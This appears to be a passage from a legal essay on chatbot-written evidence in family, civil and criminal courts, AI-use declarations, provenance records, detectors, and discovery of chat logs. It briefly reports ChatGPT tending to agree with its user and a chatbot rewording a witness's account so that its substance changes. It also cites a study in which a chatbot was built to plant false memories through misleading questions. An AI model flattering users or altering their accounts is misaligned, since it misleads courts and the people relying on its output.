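English family law is stricter than the table suggests. The 1993 Order removes only the hearsay objection, so the father can still argue that the printout is an expert opinion that no expert gave. Under the Children and Families Act 2014, a parent also needs the court's permission to instruct a person to provide expert evidence in a children's case, and the court may give permission only if the evidence is necessary to resolve the case justly. ChatGPT is not a person, so the mother may not have broken the letter of that rule. But a judge would have good reason to be suspicious of a psychological assessment that she obtained without asking the court, and the Family Procedure Rules allow the judge to exclude even admissible evidence.

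A chatbot's assessment would face fewer obstacles in an Australian case about children, because the opinion rule normally does not apply. The judge can restore the ordinary rules in exceptional circumstances, and can still exclude evidence whose value is substantially outweighed by the danger that it will mislead.

English criminal courts take a narrower approach that suits chatbots well. Under the Criminal Justice Act 2003, if a machine's account of a fact depends on information that a person supplied, the party offering it must prove that the information was accurate. HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026) introduces an article applying that Act's hearsay rule to chatbots' opinions. In a criminal trial, the mother would have to prove that what she typed about the father was true, and with that proof she would have little need for the chatbot's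 assessment. The requirement covers only accounts of fact, though, so it might not apply to "narcissistic", which could count as an opinion.

Employment tribunals often have good reason to read a chatbot's opinion of an employee, even when it is worthless as proof of what the employee did. If a manager relied on ChatGPT to decide that a chef was guilty of misconduct, the reply is evidence of how the manager made the decision, and excluding it would hide the flaw in the manager's decision from the tribunal.

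### How much the printout should count

Even after a court admits the printout, the judge can give it little or no weight. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 lists factors for weighing hearsay in ordinary English civil cases. Those factors don't strictly apply to hearsay admitted under the 1993 Order, and a chatbot's words may not be hearsay, but the list is still a useful checklist.

| Factor in the Act | The mother's printout |
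|---|---|
| Could the party reasonably have brought the original speaker to court? | Nobody can question ChatGPT, but the mother could have asked the court to appoint a psychologist |
| Did the speaker make the statement at the time of the events? | ChatGPT wrote it months after many of the messages |
| Is it hearsay within hearsay? | Much of it repeats what the mother typed |
| Did anyone involved have a motive to conceal or misrepresent? | She wants the children to live with her, and ChatGPT tends to agree with its user |
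| Did someone edit the account, or produce it with another person or for a particular purpose? | She chose 15 of 4,000 messages and asked for the report to use in court |
| Do the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent a proper assessment of its weight? | This depends partly on whether she produces the whole conversation or only the final reply |

None of these answers proves she is wrong about the father. The judge can ask her which events support each conclusion, whether she gave ChatGPT her own replies as well as his messages, and whether it would have reached the same view from his account. If she can describe particular evenings and produce the messages, the judge can rely on that evidence instead of ChatGPT's assessment. The judge should give the word "controlling" no weight if its only support is that ChatGPT used it.

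Some judges may prefer to exclude the report even where they could admit it, because discounting an opinion is hard. In the experiments on labelled advice, people with less trust in AI often changed their minds just as much. The case for reading the report is strongest when a parent has no lawyer. Her best evidence may be somewhere in it, such as a text message in which the father threatened to take the children abroad, and a judge who rejects all 12 pages because ChatGPT wrote them could miss it. The judge can avoid both problems by refusing to treat the report as evidence about the father and telling her to produce the message.

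## Declarations of AI use, drafting records and access to prompts

A judge can ask how ChatGPT contributed to a statement only if the judge knows someone used it. Some courts therefore require an AI-use declaration, which states whether and how AI helped prepare a document. The rules differ on who must make a declaration and what counts as using AI, and most would not apply to the mother in the custody example.

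### The English proposals

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, published an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, in February 2026. The working group behind it, which included judges and lawyers, saw no need for lawyers to declare AI use in written arguments, because the lawyer responsible already answers to a professional regulator. It took a stricter view of witness statements, which should be in the witness's own words.

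*Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that most respondents agreed about written arguments but were divided over witness statements. The group asked whether cross-examination and the existing signed statement of truth might be enough. Its final report, published on 29 October 2026, made 15 recommendations and changed several details.

| Question | February 2026 | October 2026 |
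|---|---|---|
| Who declares for a trial witness statement? | The lawyer who prepares it | The witness |
| What do they declare? | That AI did not generate the content, which includes altering or rephrasing the evidence | That no AI tool generated or influenced the substantive content |
| What does an expert declare? | Any use beyond administrative tasks such as transcription, and the name of the tool | AI that generated or influenced the substantive content, in enough detail for others to test the evidence |
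| Do lawyers declare AI use in written arguments? | No | No |
| Do parties need permission to use AI? | A rule letting them apply for it might help | No |
| What about self-represented litigants? | Outside the group's task | Still outside it, but the Council should urgently consider guidance |

Moving the declaration from the lawyer to the witness makes sense, because a lawyer may not know what a witness typed at home. But the new wording is harder to apply. ChatGPT turned the mother's sentence about the father asking where she was into "He persistently monitored my whereabouts". Under the February wording, a lawyer could not have made the declaration, because the chatbot had rephrased her evidence. Under the October wording, she would have to decide whether the change affected the substance. The change did affect it, but someone who asked only for better English could sincerely disagree.

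The word "influenced" could also cover a witness who discusses the events with a chatbot for an hour and then types the statement unaided. Lawyers fear that it might cover even routine preparation and research, according to Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the working group stressed the result of using AI, whichever tool produced it. The declaration would not ban any particular tool, according to Carolino's *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026). This approach protects people who use a spelling checker, but it leaves witnesses to judge how far a chatbot changed their account.

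Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the group rejected a general duty on lawyers to name their AI tools. The group instead proposed a practice direction, a set of official instructions that supplements the court rules, to explain lawyers' existing duties and the sanctions for misuse. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to write it, so the declarations are still proposals. They also concern civil courts, while family courts and employment tribunals have their own rules. A parent in a custody case would have to make the declaration only if the family rule-makers adopted something similar.

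### Experts and a social worker's use of Copilot

In a 2025 survey by the training company Bond Solon, 20 per cent of the 525 expert witnesses who responded said they had used AI in that role. So (2026) reports in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge who helped to lead the working group, told experts at a conference in November 2026 to start declaring their AI use immediately. She advised them to ask about AI when they accept a case, and to tell their solicitors how they intend to use it even if nobody raises the subject. An expert who says nothing could face searching questions in cross-examination.

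Smith expects the declaration to explain the expert's method, confirm that AI was appropriate for the task and, in exceptional cases, name the tool. Leaving out the name in other cases seems a mistake. In *Matter of Weber*, the judge could test the expert's figures on Copilot only because he knew which tool the expert had used. A witness can name a tool and still accept responsibility for the result, although the working group had worried in February that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility onto it.

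Smith's main worry was "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent", and a family case, *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), raised this concern. An independent social worker acting as an expert used Microsoft Copilot to produce a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for a child, and an addendum. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the expert's work and could not give the evidence considerable weight.

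A declaration at the start would have let the lawyers ask for the notes, or for a second assessment, before the hearing. By the time a judge discounts an expert's report, the child may have waited months for it, and replacing it adds to the delay.

### Rules in other courts

The Supreme Court of New South Wales has stricter rules than those proposed in England. Its Practice Note SC Gen 23, in force since February 2025, forbids using generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit (a sworn written statement), a witness statement or a character reference. Rephrasing counts as producing content. Affidavits and witness statements must include a declaration that nobody used AI in this way. Experts need the court's permission before they draft any part of a report with AI. If they get it, they must attach records of how they used the tool, such as their prompts.

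Singapore's courts allow a witness to produce a first draft of an affidavit with a chatbot, as long as it does not invent or embellish the evidence. Nobody has to declare AI use unless the court asks. In an April 2025 notice, the Federal Court of Australia similarly told lawyers and self-represented litigants to disclose AI use if a judge or registrar required it.

Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required a declaration for any document prepared for a case that contains AI-generated content. No declaration is required when AI only suggests changes and a person decides whether to make them. In *Lloyd's Register Canada v. Choi* (2025), the court removed a self-represented litigant's filing from the record because it contained undeclared AI content and cited nonexistent cases.

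In the United States, individual judges often set their own requirements in standing orders, which apply to every case assigned to them. A Louisiana law that came into force in August 2025 instead requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that their evidence is authentic. It also prohibits them from offering evidence that they know, or should know, is false or artificially manipulated without disclosing this. The law would cover a fake photograph, but not a mother's honest statement that includes a phrase from ChatGPT.

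| Court | Who declares | Documents | What counts as use | What can follow | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Welsh civil courts | Witnesses of fact | Witness statements | AI that generated or influenced the substantive content | Existing sanctions, or less weight | Proposed |
| English and Welsh civil courts | Experts | Expert reports | AI that generated or influenced the substantive content | Existing sanctions, or less weight | Proposed |
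| Supreme Court of New South Wales | Witnesses | Affidavits and witness statements | Generating, altering or rephrasing content | The witness cannot truthfully make the declaration | In force |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales | Experts | Expert reports | Drafting any of the content | The expert needs permission first | In force |
| Singapore's courts | Anyone the court asks | Court documents | Generative AI | Costs, or less weight | In force |
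| Federal Court of Australia | Lawyers and parties, if a judge or registrar asks | Any | Generative AI | The judge decides | Notice of April 2025 |
| Canada's Federal Court | Every party | Documents prepared for the case | Content that AI created | Costs, or removal of the document | In force |
| Federal court, Northern District of Texas | Whoever files the brief | Briefs | Any generative AI used in preparation | The judge can ask which parts | In force |
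| Judge Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | Every filing | Any generative AI used in preparation | A fine, referral to a regulator or another sanction | In force |
| Louisiana state courts | Lawyers | Evidence | Evidence the lawyer knows or should know to be false or manipulated | Contempt or professional discipline | In force |

Several of these rules cover people without lawyers, but few apply to a self-represented parent in a custody dispute. Federal courts in Canada and the United States do not normally decide custody. Most Australian parenting cases go to the Federal Circuit and Family Court, where the New South Wales practice note does not apply. Louisiana's duty applies to lawyers. Illinois state courts do hear custody cases, but the state's Supreme Court adopted a policy that does not require people to declare AI use in their pleadings.

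Singapore is the clearest exception, because its guide also covers the family courts. In England, a family judge who suspects that a parent used a chatbot can ask whether they did and what checks were made, as the judges' guidance suggests. A worker without a lawyer is more likely to face a rule requiring them to declare AI use, at least at Australia's Fair Work Commission.

### Which records are worth keeping

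A declaration tells the other side that AI played a part, but they need a record of the text's provenance (where it came from) to find out what it contributed. These records are the most useful:

| Record | What the other side can check |
|---|---|
| The first draft, saved before the chatbot saw it | Which words and claims the chatbot added, changed or removed |
| All the prompts, including follow-ups | Whether the user asked leading questions or asked for a stronger version |
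| The files and messages the user supplied | What the user left out |
| All the replies, including rejected ones | Whether the chatbot gave different answers |
| The tool, version, date and any standing instructions | Whether anything outside the conversation shaped the reply |
| The final text, with later edits | What the user chose to keep |

In the custody example, the father would learn most from the list of pasted messages, because it would show that his former partner had pasted only 15 of the 4,000. Even a full log of the conversation may not show everything the chatbot used, because some chatbots draw on details remembered from earlier conversations. Rerunning the prompts may not help either, since the company may have replaced the model.

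People can keep most of these records with little effort. A witness can save the first draft as a separate file before pasting it anywhere, then save the whole conversation the same day. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), in the Queensland Law Society's magazine, advises lawyers to keep the first draft in case they need to show that a chatbot invented nothing. In *Godwin*, the judge could not confirm that ChatGPT had changed nothing because the first drafts were missing. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* concludes that a court may be unable to tell afterwards whether the help was cosmetic or changed the substance.

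A saved draft is not conclusive. A witness could write it after the event, although the file's dates or an email to a lawyer may help to show when it existed. It may also come too late if the witness had already discussed the events with a chatbot. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a robbery, then had a chatbot ask some of them misleading questions. Those people formed more than three times as many false memories as people who were asked none. The researchers designed the chatbot to mislead, so ordinary use may do less harm, but the study shows why the best record is one made before any conversation with a chatbot.

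That kind of record saved a prosecution in England. The complainant in a rape trial was the only prosecution witness. A search of their phone found a summary of the night in question and 24 likely cross-examination questions with suggested answers. The complainant said they had used AI to prepare for court. The trial judge halted the case, ruling that this was coaching, which English law forbids, and that a fair trial had become impossible.

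The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in June 2026. May (2026), in *R v FGD*, noted that the complainant's main evidence was a recorded police interview, apparently from years before they used the chatbot. A jury could compare later answers with the AI's suggestions. May added that secret coaching by a person usually leaves no full record, whereas the court had everything the chatbot had provided. But it did not have the prompts, so nobody knew how far the complainant had steered the replies. The defence also did not accept that a chatbot had written them.

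Social workers' records may have a similar gap. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) cites research by the legal charity JUSTICE, which found that the original audio behind AI-produced notes is not kept. A social worker who gives evidence months later has only the processed text to refresh their memory. Recordings of a family's home life are sensitive, but a council could store them securely until the case ends.

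### Why detectors and labels don't settle the question

Detection programs estimate from patterns in the wording whether a text came from AI. The best ones are more accurate than their reputation suggests. The detector that researchers ran on American federal complaints raised very few false alarms. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors on human and AI-written passages. The best commercial detector made almost no mistakes on passages of ordinary length, while an open-source one did far worse.

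These results do not apply directly to witness statements. Complaints are formal documents that lawyers usually write, and the experiment mostly compared wholly human passages with wholly AI ones, whereas a witness statement may mix the two. Weaker detectors can also be unfair to people who write simple or formulaic English. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent as AI-written. Newer detectors are better, but a parent cannot know which one the other side's lawyer used.

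The main problem with detectors is that they measure only where the wording came from, and better accuracy would not solve this. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI has reworded 300 of 1,000 witness statements, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 247 statements, 240 of them correctly. But if the AI only corrected the grammar in 200 of the 240, the flag does not help the judge find the 40 in which it changed the witness's account. The detector also misses 60 reworded statements.

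Short phrases copied from a chatbot are even harder to detect. When a therapist copies "a pattern of coercive control" into an otherwise ordinary letter, a detector has almost nothing to analyse. Doughty Street Chambers raised doubts about detection over *Godwin* that are too pessimistic for long, unedited AI text but about right for a single phrase.

Some AI companies attach a signed record of origin to the images and files that their tools produce. If the mother copies a reply from the chat window into a word processor, she copies only the characters, without any such record. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, can survive copying, and Google adds one called SynthID to Gemini's text. But rewriting or translating the text weakens the pattern, and a short reply contains too few words to show it. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated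 text in a machine-readable way but exempts tools that help with standard editing, so a company may not have to mark a statement that its chatbot only polished.

### When the other side can read the chats

If nobody kept or offered the conversation, an opponent may try to obtain it through discovery. Three American rulings from early 2026 show that the outcome depends heavily on whether the user had a lawyer.

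FBI agents who searched Bradley Heppner's home found 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. He had written them to work out his defence after learning that he was the target of a fraud investigation, and later gave them to his lawyers. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, explains why the prosecutors could read them. American law protects confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Claude is not a lawyer. Heppner also could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass users' data to others, including government authorities. Giving the documents to his lawyers did not make them privileged.

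Work-product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation, did not help Heppner either. Rakoff held that it exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative. Rakoff suggested that Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had told Heppner to use it. A parent who has a lawyer should therefore ask the lawyer before discussing the case with a chatbot.

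On 10 February, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The judge refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over material about her use of AI in the lawsuit, according to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*.

*Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, decided on 30 March, concerned a self-represented manager who claimed that his employer had dismissed him because of his race. The employer wanted to know which AI tool he was using on its confidential papers. Dominguez Braswell (2026) held that the federal civil rules protect material that a "party" prepares, and that a self-represented litigant is "simultaneously the party and the advocate". She still ordered him to name the tool, because he had not shown that its name would reveal his strategy. She also barred both sides from putting confidential information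 into mainstream chatbots.

The cases are partly compatible, since Heppner was a criminal defendant with lawyers. The judges disagree more fundamentally about privacy. Rakoff treated a conversation with Claude as telling a third party. The judge in *Warner* called chatbots "tools, not persons". Dominguez Braswell observed that email also passes through companies' servers, yet nobody thinks having a Gmail account gives up all privacy. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's result, on the view that a chatbot is something a user converses with.

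Both descriptions fit, because a chatbot stores text like a notebook and replies like an adviser. But under American law, work product usually loses its protection only if an opponent has become much more likely to see it, and typing it into ChatGPT doesn't normally send it to the other parent. Dominguez Braswell's reasoning is therefore stronger for self-represented litigants. Bean Kinney's *AI Discovery After Heppner* also describes the later rulings as complicating *Heppner* for these litigants. None of these rulings binds a state family court.

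Even a court that followed *Morgan* might let the father read the mother's chat. Work-product protection covers preparation for litigation, so it probably doesn't cover a question such as "Is this coercive control?" if she asked it before she expected a court case. If she attached ChatGPT's reply to her statement, she would probably have to disclose her prompts too, since fairness normally requires a party who relies on part of a conversation to reveal the rest. *Chat GPT prompts* (2025), a post on the family barrister's blog Pink Tape, reports that lawyers in English family cases have already used ChatGPT prompts as evidence, much as they use internet search histories.

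English law protects advice from lawyers but not from other advisers. In 2013 the Supreme Court refused to extend this protection to accountants who give tax advice. Sir Colin Birss discussed whether it could ever cover a chatbot in his April 2026 speech *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). He had asked ChatGPT whether he could sue a builder who broke his window, and thought the exchange looked just like one between a client and a lawyer. He took no position on extending the protection, but said the requirement of confidentiality would still be an obstacle.

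He quoted the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals and had dealt with two cases in which lawyers used AI and cited nonexistent judgments. The tribunal held that uploading confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT puts them "on the internet in the public domain", breaches client confidentiality and waives privilege. Lawyers who do it might be referred to their regulator, and should be referred to the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law.

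The tribunal's description is too broad. A document in someone's private ChatGPT account isn't on a public website that the other side could search, and Birss himself suggested there might be more to say about the facts. But a lawyer who uploads a psychologist's report on a child still gives it to an outside company without permission, which is reason enough not to upload it.

English law restricts what people may pass on from children's cases heard in private, and it is unsettled how this applies to entering the evidence into a chatbot. Litigation privilege protects some communications made to prepare for a court case. In 1996, however, the House of Lords refused to apply it to an expert's report in a child-protection case, because such proceedings are not essentially a contest between two sides. A parent facing a council's application should therefore not assume that a chat about the case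 will stay private.

### Objections to declarations

People can use a chatbot without leaving visible traces, so a declaration rule may mainly burden those who admit using one, as happened in *Godwin*. The working group acknowledged in its interim report that self-represented litigants might ignore the requirement.

A rule that covers every witness partly corrects this. Witnesses would have to make a true declaration, sign a false one or break the rule by omitting it. English courts can already treat a knowingly false statement of truth as contempt of court. That will not deter someone prepared to invent an assault. The rule could help the larger group who never realised that a chatbot's rewording mattered, provided the form explained this before they signed. Experts have more to lose, since a false declaration could end a career.

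Declarations could also lead to arguments about software instead of the dispute. In *FGD*, the court adjourned the trial for some days to search the phone, the jury gave no verdict, and the complainant faced a retrial on allegations that were already old. May was concerned about the breadth of the order to download the whole phone, and warned that complainants who use AI may open themselves to more intrusive searches. The search found highly relevant documents, so a rule against searching would not have been fair either.

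Judges can limit these arguments by asking about wording only where it matters. It doesn't matter who phrased "I collected the children at six." If the mother's statement contains "persistently monitored my whereabouts", the judge can ask for the first draft and which evenings she means, without examining the rest of what she has typed. A declaration that identifies the paragraphs affected by AI use, as Judge Arteaga requires, makes this easier.

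The burden on people with disabilities or little schooling is a more serious problem. The interim report treated accessibility software as an administrative use that nobody needs to declare. That would cover dictation software, but it does not clearly cover a chatbot that takes a confused account from a father with a learning disability and puts the events in order. Under the New South Wales rule, he could not use the chatbot for his affidavit at all, while someone with money could pay a lawyer to do the same job.

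An outright ban seems excessive when a simple safeguard exists. The father could use his phone to record himself telling the story before he opens the chatbot. He wouldn't need to be able to write, and the judge could hear what he said in his own words. He might need help saving the recording, which court staff, a charity or an intermediary could give.

Chatbots often help people without lawyers to present a case. Birss said in his speech that their documents can be very long and wrong, but that he and other judges often find these cases clearer and more coherent than they used to expect. In *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026), he suggests a strict page limit on outlining the case. That would deal with the length of AI-drafted claims without requiring proof of who wrote them, although some people might need a chatbot's help to stay within it.

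Declaring AI use may also prejudice readers, as the experiments on medical advice suggest. A judge who sees "AI assisted with this statement" could discount a truthful account without knowing whether ChatGPT had corrected punctuation or supplied an accusation. Singapore's approach avoids some of this prejudice by leaving the court to ask about AI use when there is a reason, but a father without a lawyer may not know he can ask the court to inquire.

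A more specific declaration would leave less to guesswork. The mother could write: "I typed the first draft myself on 3 March. I asked ChatGPT to correct the spelling and shorten the draft. I rejected the words 'coercive control', which it suggested for paragraph 9. I attach the draft and the full conversation."
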